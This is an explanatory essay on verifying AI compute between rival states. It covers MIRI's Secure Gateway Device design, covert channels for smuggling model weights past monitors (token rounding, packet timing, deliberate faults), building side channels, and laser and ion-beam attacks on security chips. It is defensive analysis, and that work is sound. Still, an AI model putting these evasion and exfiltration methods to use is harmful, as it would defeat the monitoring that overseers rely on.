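Rivals can probably record what AI chips do without sharing a chip, because each state can install its own device and watch everything the other's device sends out. Restricting the chips this way is much harder. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation, has made the fullest case for doing without shared chips. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, he recommends that the field give very low priority to general-purpose processors and AI accelerators that two rival states could both trust.

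Cankaya's main reason is that nobody can show that a chip has nothing hidden in it, since a change in doping alone can be almost invisible. The long nuclear record and the Oxford Martin survey of chip manufacture both support him. Another reason is time, because he wants hardware that states could deploy within weeks or months of an agreement, and he calls a globally trusted supply chain for processors "a monumental logistical challenge".

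Cankaya's advice does not entirely rule out a simple module. A fixed-function tap is neither a general-purpose processor nor an accelerator, and he thinks its circuits may be simple enough to inspect. He sees no conflict between inspecting a chip and monitoring its output, but he expects monitoring to be ready much sooner.

### The Secure Gateway Device, step by step

Suppose the verifier brings its own hashing chip into the host's data centre. The host can't see inside the chip, but if it gets an exact copy of the chip's output, it can recompute every hash, just as it could with a shared tap.

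Cankaya and colleagues apply this idea to all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. Their Secure Gateway Device sits just inside the point where the host decrypts traffic from the internet. When an AI model's answer leaves the building, it goes through these steps:

1. Each side has a device that generates random numbers. Ahead of time, the two devices exchange hashes of their numbers, then reveal the numbers and combine them.
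2. An active warden overwrites the free fields in the packet headers with the combined numbers. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.
3. Glass splitters before and after the warden copy the light, so both sides can check the warden's work.
4. The verifier's chip hashes the contents of each group of packets, leaving out the headers.
5. The hashes pass through a re-timer that the host controls. It turns the light into electrical bits and sends them on as new light, again on a fixed schedule.
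6. A splitter gives the host a copy of the hashes, which the host compares with its own.
7. Another splitter returns the re-timer's output to the verifier's chip, which checks that the host passed on every hash unchanged.

Each side notes for itself when the hashes arrive, because a timestamp from the chip could hide a message in its last digits.

The random numbers overwrite any messages hidden in packet headers. When a data centre opens a connection, it picks one of about 28,000 port numbers for the receiving computer to send its reply to. Hiding one bit in each choice, at 1,000 connections a second, would leak about 10 megabytes a day without changing a hash of the contents. The warden can't set every field to zero, because some of the values have to be unpredictable.

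If either side chose the replacement values alone, it could encode a message in them, so the two sides generate them together. For example, if the host commits to 0110 and the verifier to 1011, they write a 1 wherever the digits differ and a 0 wherever they match, which gives 1101. As with the random placement of logic on an FPGA, neither side can control the result. Both devices know the result before the warden uses it, so the host still has to stop the verifier's device from sending it out.

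The verifier's chip could send correct hashes while hiding a message by varying its laser's wavelength or the gaps between hashes. The re-timer removes these variations by converting the light into bits and sending them out on its own schedule.

| Part | Who relies on it | What protects the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing chip | Verifier | The host recomputes every hash |
| Re-timer | Host | The verifier's chip checks what comes out |
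| Random number devices | Each side relies on its own | Both commit before revealing |
| Active warden | Neither | Both compare the traffic before and after it |
| Splitters, and isolators that let light through in one direction | Both | Either side can inspect them |
| Guards, cameras and enclosures | Both | Each side can take part in the guarding |

A single false hash has room for a 256-bit secret key, so the re-timer should hold each batch until the host's own computation agrees.

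The verifier can also guess the data behind a correct hash if the hash covers too little of it. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a chip as fast as those used for Bitcoin mining would need at most a month to guess almost any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens. Hashing 100 packets together would prevent this, so the host would not need to mix secret random numbers into the hashes.

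### Why a splitter is easier to inspect than a chip

In the simplest splitter, two glass fibres are fused together so that light leaks from the core of one into the other. Cankaya, in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, points out that it contains no transistors or firmware, and that glass is transparent. Chip inspectors may have to find three wrong gates among 50,000 that look much alike, whereas an inspector with a microscope only has to confirm that a splitter contains nothing but glass, since any electronics would be evidence of cheating. Either state could also remove a splitter without warning, replace it with a spare and take the original to a laboratory.

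Each side still needs a receiver to turn its copy of the light into bits. It has to trust that receiver, but it no longer has to convince its rival to trust it. China would therefore have good reason to insist on links slow enough to work without signal processors, which are mostly American.

### What researchers have tested

So far, the evidence for the complete device is a Python simulation by Cankaya and colleagues, which handled about 39 megabits a second. Their upper estimate for the output of a data centre with 100,000 accelerators is about 320 gigabits a second, roughly 8,000 times as much. Speed is probably not the main obstacle, since other engineers have built wardens that work at 100 gigabits a second. But nobody has yet built the whole device, with chips from rival sides checking each other, or had a team of experts try to break it.

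Several ways of hiding messages would remain even if the device worked as designed. Most of them would let the host smuggle out the results of secret work.

| Hidden channel | Estimated capacity | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of packets sent in each 10-millisecond window | About 1,900 bits a second on a 100-gigabit link | Fix the number for each connection |
| Order of packets from different connections | Potentially very high | Fix the order |
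| Small variations in AI output | About 40 million bits a second from 200,000 accelerators | Reproduce the output exactly |
| Faked hardware failures | About 1,250 bits a day from 200,000 accelerators | Watch for unusual failure rates |
| Messages hidden in incoming prompts | No limit | Left to later research |

AI output is the most serious outgoing channel. The host can hide about 0.1 bits per token within the rounding differences that a checker has to tolerate. With 200,000 accelerators each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the host could send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The combined rate is 400,000 times Cankaya's guess of 100 hidden bits a second for a cleaned-up link, so that guess is only plausible if checkers can reproduce the output exactly.

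Exact reproduction looks feasible for models that serve users. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that makes its model's output repeatable, supposedly with little loss of speed. A reader of *A system overview* objected that a single unpredictable component in the software would prevent an exact match. After an exchange with Cankaya, the reader accepted that this was less of a problem for serving users, but not for training.

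The gateway can't stop secret work from running, because the host can hide instructions in ordinary prompts. It can only make the results hard to get out. This protects well against stealing a large model, but much less well against a secret calculation whose answer is a single number.

### Guarding the building

Tapping the fibres works only if data has no other way out. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) lists many other routes. Researchers have used vibrations to send 17 megabits a second through six centimetres of steel, and radio emissions from ordinary memory chips to send 100,000 bits a second through a concrete wall. Power cables and cooling water can also carry signals.

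The proposed defence combines metal enclosures, jammers, sensors and unannounced inspections. It is designed to limit leaks to a few thousand bits a second, because stopping them completely would cost far more. At 5,000 bits a second, copying a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years. MIRI estimates that the materials would cost less than 1 per cent of the cluster's price, but this figure is rough and comes from three weeks of research.

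The guards also have to protect the verifier's chip from the host, which won't want the chip to leave the building because it will have read all the traffic. With separate chips, neither side has to inspect the other's silicon, but they still have to agree on who keeps the equipment, an old dispute in nuclear inspections.

### Letting several modules vote

Engineers often deal with unreliable parts by running several and comparing the results. Aarne and Petrie suggest passing everything through two processors, one designed and made by each bloc. The device would lock if their outputs differed. But both blocs would have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs, so Aarne and Petrie propose putting one enclosure inside another, with each bloc making one. The Secure Gateway Device avoids a shared comparison by giving each side its own copy to compare for itself.

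With three modules from different makers, a majority vote could keep the system running when one breaks down. The voting circuit would need only five gates to output a 1 for each bit where at least two of the three inputs are 1. If the hashes arrive one bit at a time, the same five gates can process every bit. Engineers could build those gates from transistors large enough to see with the naked eye, although the circuits that synchronize the three inputs would add some complexity.

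Majority voting works well against breakdowns, but between rivals it lets two parties outvote the third, as does approving updates with two signatures out of three. A neutral state could side with the verifier to release the host's secrets, or with the host to approve a false record. Requiring all three to agree prevents both, but it also lets any one of them stop the system.

*A system overview* accepts that drawback for the computers that examine the host's records. It calls for at least three, from different supply chains, and a result is released only if they all agree. The gateway needs no neutral party, and the host and the verifier have little reason to collude.

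Voting also relies on the modules failing independently. If each of three modules independently has a 1 per cent chance of containing a hidden flaw, the chance that two or more are flawed is about 0.03 per cent. But if all three use the same bought-in circuit block, and that block has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, there is a 1 per cent chance that all three share the flaw, and voting gives no protection against it.

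Even separate teams tend to make similar mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported that among 27 versions of a program written independently by students, several failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would explain. Makers of treaty modules would all follow one specification and might well borrow the same open-source code. *A system overview* mentions SAFER PATH, a security design that relies on different kinds of processors checking one another, but the SAFER PATH prototype used 30 identical cores on a single FPGA.

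### What a disagreement reveals

If the verifier's chip reports one hash and the host computes another, the host could give its stored traffic to a third machine to recompute the hash. If the result matches the verifier's hash, the host's computation was wrong. If it matches the host's hash, the verifier's chip may have malfunctioned, or the verifier may have tried to use it to leak a secret, but the host may also have altered its stored traffic. A stray particle that flipped one bit could cause the same mismatch. With three modules, one that disagrees with the other two would normally be suspected, but it may be correct if the other two share a flaw.

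A device can also be rigged to send a message through deliberate disagreements. Cankaya warns that each deliberate fault can leak one bit, and wants the two sides to agree on how many faults to tolerate. A fault can leak more than one bit if its timing also carries information. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so a single fault timed to the second can convey about 21 bits. If the hashes are sent in hourly batches, the same fault conveys fewer than 10 bits.

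Another objection to *A system overview* is that, if false alarms were frequent, a cheating host could keep its violations within their normal level until the verifier learned to ignore the alarms. This is a serious problem for AI inspectors, which have to judge what a piece of work was for. It matters less for hashes, which should rarely differ by accident if the equipment is reliable.

Raising the alarm is also unsolved. If the verifier's chip detects the re-timer altering a hash, it can report this only through the re-timer. The chip could sign its hashes so that the host could block them but not forge them, and the verifier would treat a missing hash as an alarm. But many signature schemes let the signer choose a random number, and the chip could hide information in that choice. The states would need a scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message.

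### The case for a shared or built-in device

Supporters of flexHEG prefer to put the monitoring device next to the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a guarantee processor that can read everything that goes in or out of the accelerator, along with some of its internal state.

This is an advantage over optical taps. Many racks connect their accelerators with copper cables, and no passive part can split the signals in them. A copper tap has to digitise each signal and send it on again. Cankaya expects such taps to need at least a year of preparation before manufacture, and help from the companies that make the switches or signal repeaters. Some newer Nvidia systems also encrypt traffic with keys that even the data centre's owner can't read, so a tap would record only scrambled data that nobody could check later.

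A built-in device also leaves fewer cables and connections to guard. Petrie and Aarne point out that signals are much harder to tamper with if they never leave the chip. If the guarantee processor is part of the accelerator's die, nobody can divert accelerators from the factory before the processor is added. However, a large data centre would have thousands of enclosures to protect, and each would need to resist an owner who has years to try to break into it.

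The best argument for a shared device is local enforcement, in which the device itself can switch off accelerators. A host can accept the verifier's hashing chip because a wrong hash is easy to detect and does limited harm. If the verifier's chip could also switch off accelerators, the host might discover a fault only after its work had stopped. Giving each side its own switch doesn't solve this. If either switch is enough to stop the accelerators, the verifier can sabotage the host, and if both are needed, the host can veto every stop.

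Aarne and Petrie think one bloc could make protective enclosures for the other's chips, but probably not the guarantee processors, because a deliberate flaw in the licensing system might let the maker restrict those chips in unexpected ways. A shared module that both sides trust could enforce conditions they had agreed on and inspected, which they could not do well by watching each other's outputs.

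Flexible guarantee processors are poorly suited to inspection by rivals because they run general-purpose software and could take years to reach most data centres. A shared module that only counted licences would be much easier to check, but it would lack the close access that makes the built-in processors attractive.

### Each side still needs a simple device

In the gateway, the host can check the verifier's chip, but nobody checks it for the verifier. If the host found a way to make the chip skip certain packets, the host would have no reason to report the missing hashes. The verifier therefore needs a chip that stays reliable even when the host chooses the data it reads.

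Software makes this difficult. If a program uses the length given in a packet without checking it, an overlong packet can overwrite the program's memory and let the host run its own code. Fixed-function logic has no program to replace, but the host can still exploit a badly written rule. In IPv4, a widely used version of the internet protocol, a header can be anywhere from 20 to 60 bytes long. If the chip skips the header and hashes the rest, the host can declare a 60-byte header and hide data in the extra 40 bytes. A few gates could detect this by flagging any header longer than 20 bytes.

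*A system overview* therefore suggests that its software-free taps read only the addressing information around the contents. It describes formal verification as the only adequate defence against software attacks, but one that is practical only for very small devices. Even the powerful machines that examine the records would receive their instructions from a small device.

Keeping the chip simple also makes it easier for a state to make its own. Cankaya proposes that each side rely only on chips it made and assembled itself, which rules out the newest processes for most countries. But a state with a 65 nm factory could make a hashing chip for slow links. It would not have to publish the layout, avoid look-alike cells or hand over samples for its rival to take apart, because the rival would check the chip's output. It would still need to prove the logic correct and make sure nobody in its own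 factory had changed it.

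## Does simplicity help defenders or attackers find the weaknesses?

Simplicity helps defenders more than attackers as long as the states can still change the design, mainly because a small design has fewer flaws. After installation, the advantage shifts toward attackers. The host has years to attack a chip with large parts and a layout it already knows, and an attack that works on one module will work on all the others.

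### The dispute over openness

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs advised designers of military ciphers to assume that the enemy knows how the cipher works, so that its security depends only on the key. Two states that share a module have to assume the same, because both have the design. They could also publish the design, but security engineers have long disagreed about whether that helps, because outsiders who find a flaw may either report it or exploit it.

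Ross Anderson's 2002 paper *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* argues that under ideal conditions, openness helps attackers and defenders equally. Testers find the most obvious flaws first, so after *t* hours of testing, a large program fails at a rate of roughly *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on how well the programmers wrote it. Suppose hiding the source code makes every flaw five times harder to find. Then 10,000 hours of testing without the code achieve only as much as 2,000 hours with it, and an attacker who had the code could break in after about 2,000 hours. But an attacker without the code works five times more slowly, so breaking in takes about 10,000 hours, the same as if everyone had had the code from the start.

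Anderson later spelled out the assumptions behind this result in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. There must be enough flaws for statistics to work, the flaws must be independent, people must find them at random, and somebody must fix each one as soon as it is found. A small module has too few flaws to meet the first assumption. The result is therefore of little use for a simple module, though it may be a fair guide to the software on a flexible one.

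Anderson also explains why a large number of obscure flaws favours attackers. Suppose a program has a million flaws, each of which would take an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker needs only one flaw and will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the one the attacker uses.

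Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, first presented in 2004, doubted that finding flaws pays at all. Publishing a flaw with its fix tells attackers about it, and many owners install fixes late. By his reasoning, publication reduces the total harm only if

*p* × (*S* + *H*) > *H*

where *p* is the chance that an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw, *S* is the harm attackers do while only they know about it, and *H* is the harm they do after publication. If *S* is half of *H*, publication pays only when *p* is above two-thirds.

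Rescorla assumed that people find flaws in random order and that makers publish each flaw and its fix together. He studied 1,391 flaws and found only weak evidence that programs run out of them. At best, people found half of the remaining flaws every two and a half years. Ozment replied in 2005 with data on OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security. Reports of flaws in its older code were becoming less frequent, though a later study with more data found a slower decline than he had calculated.

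Rescorla's objection applies to products already in use. Before anyone has installed a module, publishing a flaw harms nobody, so *H* is close to zero and almost any chance of rediscovery justifies searching for flaws. After installation, a published flaw in fixed logic would stay exploitable until every module had been replaced, so the objection would apply in full.

### Flaws that one side wants to keep

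Rival states, as a group, do not want to fix every weakness they find, although both arguments assume that defenders do. Anderson and Moore point out in *Information Security Economics* that incentives are becoming as important as technical design when a system's owners have conflicting interests.

Most flaws in a treaty module would have a victim and a beneficiary. A flaw that lets the host drop packets from the log harms the verifier, while a flaw that leaks the traffic harms the host. Only the victim has a reason to report the flaw. Governments have kept flaws to themselves before. Anderson noted that the US government preferred to hear about flaws in some products first, so that its police and intelligence agencies could exploit them for a while.

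Suppose two states examine the design independently, and each finds a given flaw with probability *p*. If the state that the flaw would harm finds it, the states fix it. If neither finds it, it remains, but nobody can use it yet. The flaw is dangerous if only the state that would benefit from it finds it, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*).

| Chance that each state finds a flaw | Victim finds it | Neither finds it | Only the beneficiary finds it |
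|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 81% | 9% |
| 30% | 30% | 49% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 80% | 80% | 4% | 16% |
| 95% | 95% | 0.25% | 4.75% |

A flaw is most dangerous when each state has a 50 per cent chance of finding it. If a complicated module has 50 flaws and each state has a 0.3 chance of finding each one, the module will have on average 50 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 10.5 exploitable flaws, meaning flaws that the attacker finds and the defender misses. A simple module with 2 flaws, each with a 0.8 chance of being found, will have on average 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured them for a real module.

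In this example the simple module does 33 times better. Most of the improvement comes from having 25 times fewer flaws, and easier searching contributes only a factor of 1.3. Making a complicated design easier to search without simplifying it could even increase the number of exploitable flaws. If better documentation raised *p* from 0.1 to 0.3, the expected number among the 50 flaws would rise from 4.5 to 10.5.

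The simple module is still not safe, because there is a 29 per cent chance that at least one of its two flaws is exploitable, and an attacker may need only one.

### Unequal skill and late searches

One state may be better at finding flaws than the other. If the state that would benefit from a flaw finds it with probability *b* and the victim finds it with probability *v*, the chance that it is exploitable is *b*(1 − *v*). Suppose the stronger state finds 90 per cent of the flaws in the simple module and 50 per cent in the complicated one, while the weaker state finds 60 per cent and 15 per cent. Suppose also that half of the flaws favour each state.

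| Expected exploitable flaws | Simple module | Complicated module |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring the stronger state | 0.36 | 10.6 |
| Favouring the weaker state | 0.06 | 1.9 |

The stronger state has an advantage of about six to one with either module, but it would hold on average only about a third of a flaw in the simple module, compared with more than ten in the complex one. The weaker state therefore has especially strong reason to prefer a simple design. It could also ask for a neutral laboratory, which would report flaws whichever side they favoured. If the two states were equally skilled and a laboratory also found 80 per cent of the flaws, the expected number in the simple module would fall from 0.32 to 0.064.

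A planted flaw is more dangerous than an accidental one because the state that planted it knows about it from the start. That state can exploit the flaw whenever the other side misses it, which happens 20 per cent of the time in the simple module and 70 per cent in the complicated one. Planting several flaws raises the chance that at least one goes unnoticed, but also the risk of exposure. A state that planted five would have a 17 per cent chance of getting them all past inspectors in the complicated module and a 0.03 per cent chance in the simple one.

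The beneficiary can also keep searching after installation, when the victim can no longer easily fix weaknesses. The table shows the effect if only the beneficiary does this, again assuming the two states are equally skilled.

| Expected exploitable flaws | Simple module | Complicated module |
|---|---|---|
| No late search | 0.32 | 10.5 |
| Late search finds half of what the beneficiary first missed | 0.36 | 22.75 |
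| Late search finds everything | 0.40 | 35 |

A late search barely matters for the simple module, because the first search leaves few flaws to find. If the late search finds everything, the beneficiary can exploit every flaw the victim missed. The danger then no longer peaks at 50 per cent, and any improvement in the victim's first search reduces it.

In a reciprocal agreement, a flaw that lets the host cheat would harm each state as a verifier but help it as a host, so a state that found the flaw might keep quiet. Keeping quiet is riskier with the simple module, because there is an 80 per cent chance that the rival has found the flaw too, compared with 30 per cent for the complicated module.

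### Prizes for breaking a small chip

Some makers of small security chips have invited people to attack their products, and the results give a rough idea of how many flaws such chips contain. In August 2024 the British company Raspberry Pi launched the RP2350, a microcontroller that costs about a dollar and is supposed to run only software its owner has approved. It offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from the chip's permanent memory within a month.

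Nobody succeeded, so the company extended the deadline to the end of the year and doubled the prize. According to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, the company then received four valid entries and paid the full $20,000 for each. A team the company had hired found a fifth flaw.

| Method | Where the flaw was | Fixed by July 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupting the memory's power | Circuit that reads the security settings | Yes |
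| Disturbing the chip's supply voltage | Start-up software | Yes |
| Laser pulse | Start-up software | Yes |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Start-up software | Yes |
| Imaging with an ion beam | The memory itself | No |

All five attacks required physical access. When the company announced them, owners could guard against three by changing settings or storing secrets differently, but not against the power interruption or the laser. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* describes the revised chip, which fixed four of the flaws by changing only the wiring layers. The revised chip came out almost a year after the original, and by then the company had sold more than half a million of its own boards with the original.

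In *Security through Transparency*, Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025) emphasise that their attacks worked despite circuits designed to stop them. Raspberry Pi admitted that it had overestimated both its detectors for voltage disturbances and the cost and difficulty of a laser attack.

A fixed-function module would have avoided three of the five flaws because it has no start-up software. But the power flaw was in a fixed circuit that reads a few settings when the chip turns on, and a simple module might well contain a similar circuit. Marius Muench, one of the winners, said his attack took several months and involved many dead ends, so inspectors who gave up after the quiet first month would have approved a chip with at least five flaws.

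Ledger Donjon, the security laboratory of the French cryptocurrency wallet maker Ledger, also broke the revised chip. Its paper *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) describes using a laser to reopen a debugging connection that was supposed to be permanently closed. The attack required about $250,000 of equipment, which any state could afford.

A second challenge, which offers $20,000 for an attack on the chip's encryption software, has gone better for the defenders. The software's designers hardened it against attacks that measure power use. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* reports that nobody had won after almost six months. The company then removed one of the defences to make the task easier and extended the deadline to October 2026. This is encouraging, but a state would have far more than $20,000 at stake.

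TROPIC01 is closer to a treaty module, since it is a dedicated security chip with a public design. Its maker, Tropic Square, gave samples to Ledger's laboratory for an audit that began in December 2025. By late January the laboratory had used a laser to make the chip run unauthorised software, although Ledger Donjon's *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element* reports that the protected storage for secrets withstood the attack. Crypto India Magazine's *Trezor and Tropic Square Disclose TROPIC01 Chip Vulnerability in Safe 7 Wallet* reports that Tropic Square can't fix the chips already in use but has a hardened version in production.

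Ledger competes with Trezor, the wallet maker that uses TROPIC01 and is Tropic Square's sister company, so in this case a rival did report a flaw. But a government that found a way to cheat on a treaty would have far more to gain from keeping quiet than Ledger did.

A narrow purpose does not guarantee that a chip is secure. *DeepCover DS28C36* (Abdellatif and Hériveaux, 2023) describes a successful laser attack on a small chip that does little more than store secrets and perform cryptography.

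### Bigger features are easier to attack

Older processes produce chips with larger features, which makes them easier to photograph but also easier to attack. An attacker can read a signal by touching a wire with a fine needle, or change a circuit by cutting and rejoining wires with an ion beam. Both are easier when the wires are wide and the chip has few layers of wiring.

Laser attacks also work better on chips with larger features. A lens can focus near-infrared light to a spot about one micrometre across, roughly the same limit that blurs Huang's infrared photographs. At 130 nm the spot fits inside a single logic gate, so an attacker can choose which gate to disturb. At 28 nm it can cover more than one small gate, which makes the effect harder to control. But Ledger's laboratory still changed the two bits it needed on the RP2350, a 40 nm chip, so moving to a slightly newer node offers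 limited protection.

Knowing the layout also saves the attacker time. Ledger's laboratory had to locate its target by recording the faint light that transistors give off as they switch, but the host of a treaty module could look up the target's location in the approved design.

But a small module also leaves room for more protection. Its designers could build three copies of every circuit, place them far apart and take a majority vote, so an attacker would have to disturb two copies in the same way at the same moment. This would increase a 50,000-cell module to about 150,000 cells, and photographing it at 90 nm would take about 12 hours instead of four.

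Storing extra copies of a security setting is not enough if an attacker can get the same result another way. The RP2350 chip stores its critical settings in several copies and determines each one by a vote among the copies. But a separate register can override the setting that closes the debugging connection, and Ledger's laboratory attacked that register. Inspectors are more likely to notice such a bypass in a small design.

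A module is also easier to defend if it holds nothing worth stealing, but a tap that signs its records needs a secret key. The ion-beam attack on the RP2350 targeted antifuse memory, which many designers consider one of the safest places for a key. So far the attack reveals only the combined value of each pair of bits, and the chip's maker suggests ways to defeat it by storing secrets differently. Giving every tap its own key would limit the damage, because a host that destroyed one module to read its key could not forge records from the others.

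### Copies to practise on

Anderson observed in 2002 that people can often reverse engineer hardware with surprisingly little effort but may lack the capital to manufacture a copy. Capital is much less of an obstacle with an old manufacturing process, since many factories can run it and the upfront costs are small for a state. With a shared module, neither state has to reverse engineer the chip, because both already have the layout.

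A copy of the tap would be very useful for practicing attacks, even without the signing key it would need to pass as genuine. *A system overview* warns that a state could secretly test attacks on replicas and use only the attacks that prove reliable. A host with its own factory could ruin thousands of copies while learning how to attack the tap.

The host would need an almost perfect attack to cheat on a large scale without being caught. If an attack works 99 per cent of the time and any failure alerts the verifier, it would probably work on one module, but the chance of it working on all of 1,000 modules is about 1 in 23,000. For an even chance, the host would need a failure rate below about 1 in 1,400.

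The victim can practise too, and what it learns is most useful before the states approve the design. Copies that are cheap to make therefore help both sides at first, but mostly help the attacker after approval.

### One flaw in every module

If every module has the same design, they all share any flaw in it. Banks had this problem with the processors that protect cash machine PINs. For about 20 years, few people outside the payments industry took any interest in these devices. According to Anderson, researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

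Ansari compares a single guarantee processor in a protective enclosure with Petrie's thousands of small security blocks. The enclosed processor is easier to protect but is a single point of failure, while the blocks back one another up but are exposed across the chip. Having thousands of blocks doesn't help against a mistake in how they check signatures, because every block would contain it.

Using two different designs instead of one should reassure a verifier that fears large-scale cheating, but it is worse for a host that fears spying. Suppose each design has a 29 per cent chance of containing an exploitable flaw, as in the earlier illustration, and each goes into half of the modules. If the flaws are independent, the chance that every module is exploitable drops to 9 per cent, but the chance that at least one design is exploitable rises to 50 per cent. The host is worse off because one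 exploitable module may be enough to lose its secrets.

Both sides would do better if every link had one module of each design and a hash counted only when the two agreed. A cheat or a spy would then usually have to defeat both. *A system overview* recommends something similar for its taps, with each device as small as possible and from a different supply chain. The real chance of a shared flaw would probably be higher than 9 per cent, given how often separate teams make the same mistakes. A small design makes this precaution much easier, because a second team has less to build and check.

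### Searching with AI before the design is final

In 2026, AI made flaws much easier to find. In early August, researchers at the security company Calif, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found a way to take over machines running PHP, the software behind about 70 per cent of websites. Pearlman (2026) recounts in *PHP2Shell* how a small group kept the discovery secret for about ten weeks while it prepared a fix. The fix changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. Then details leaked, and the PHP project had to release the fix early, on 21 October.

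The flaws affected every version of PHP released since 2012, and people had come close to finding them before. In Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*, an engineer who audited PHP in 2024 recalls reporting two problems in the same part of the code and classifying one as only a crash. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, notes that PHP's small team of maintainers knew about this defect from then on. In 2026, three teams independently turned it into a working attack within six weeks.

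*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI stressed that AI had found the flaws before attackers did. That helped, but PHP was already running on millions of machines, so publication started the kind of race that worried Rescorla, between owners installing the fix and attackers using the flaw. Two states that found a flaw in a module before installing it would face no such race. They would also have far less to search. The PHP fix alone was nearly three times as long as the hardware code for Princeton's Sentry prototype.

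The 2024 audit shows that finding a defect is not enough if nobody recognises how serious it is. The designers of a small module could fix every oddity without first working out whether it was exploitable.

Easier searching raises *p* for both states, but whether this increases or reduces the number of exploitable flaws depends on where *p* starts. If AI raised *p* from 0.1 to 0.5 for the complicated module, the expected number would rise from 4.5 to 12.5, whereas raising *p* from 0.8 to 0.95 for the simple module would reduce it from 0.32 to about 0.1.

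In the model so far, the two states search independently, but the three PHP teams all found the same defect. Overlap helps the victim, because the beneficiary is then less likely to know about a flaw that the victim has missed. If the correlation between the two searches is *r*, the chance that only the beneficiary finds a flaw becomes (1 − *r*) × *p*(1 − *p*). A correlation of 0.5 would halve the expected number of these flaws, to 0.16 for the simple module and 5.25 for the complicated one. But one famous case is weak evidence that searches usually overlap this much, and a state with a much better AI model would probably find flaws that its rival could not.

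Future models are a bigger concern because the modules might stay in place for ten years or more, and the host could use each new model to search the same unchanged design. It would be prudent to assume that these searches eventually find every flaw. If the victim had found 95 per cent of the flaws in the simple module, the expected number left to exploit would be 0.1. If it had found half of those in the complicated module, 25 would remain. AI therefore favours the side that searches before the design is final only if that search finds nearly all the flaws, which is much more realistic for a small design. A formal proof can help by ruling out whole classes of flaw that future models might otherwise find.

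A state can estimate how many flaws it has missed by having two of its own teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 8 flaws, the other finds 9, and 6 are on both lists. The second team found 6 of the first team's 8, or 75 per cent. If it also found 75 per cent of all the flaws, its 9 imply a total of 12. The teams have found 11 between them, so about one remains. The estimate will be too low if both teams use similar AI tools and miss the same flaws. Rivals could not rely on comparing their lists in this way, because each could leave out the flaws it hoped to exploit.

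Searching the design code would also miss much of what went wrong with the small security chips. It would not show that an ion beam can read a supposedly secure memory, and it would not reliably predict which bits a laser can flip. The states would also have to attack finished chips. They could manufacture a trial batch, pay outsiders to break it, and correct the wiring layers before ordering the final version. The history of the RP2350 suggests that a month of such attacks would be far too short. Even a year might not be enough, since Ledger's laboratory published its attack on the revised chip 14 months after the chip's release.
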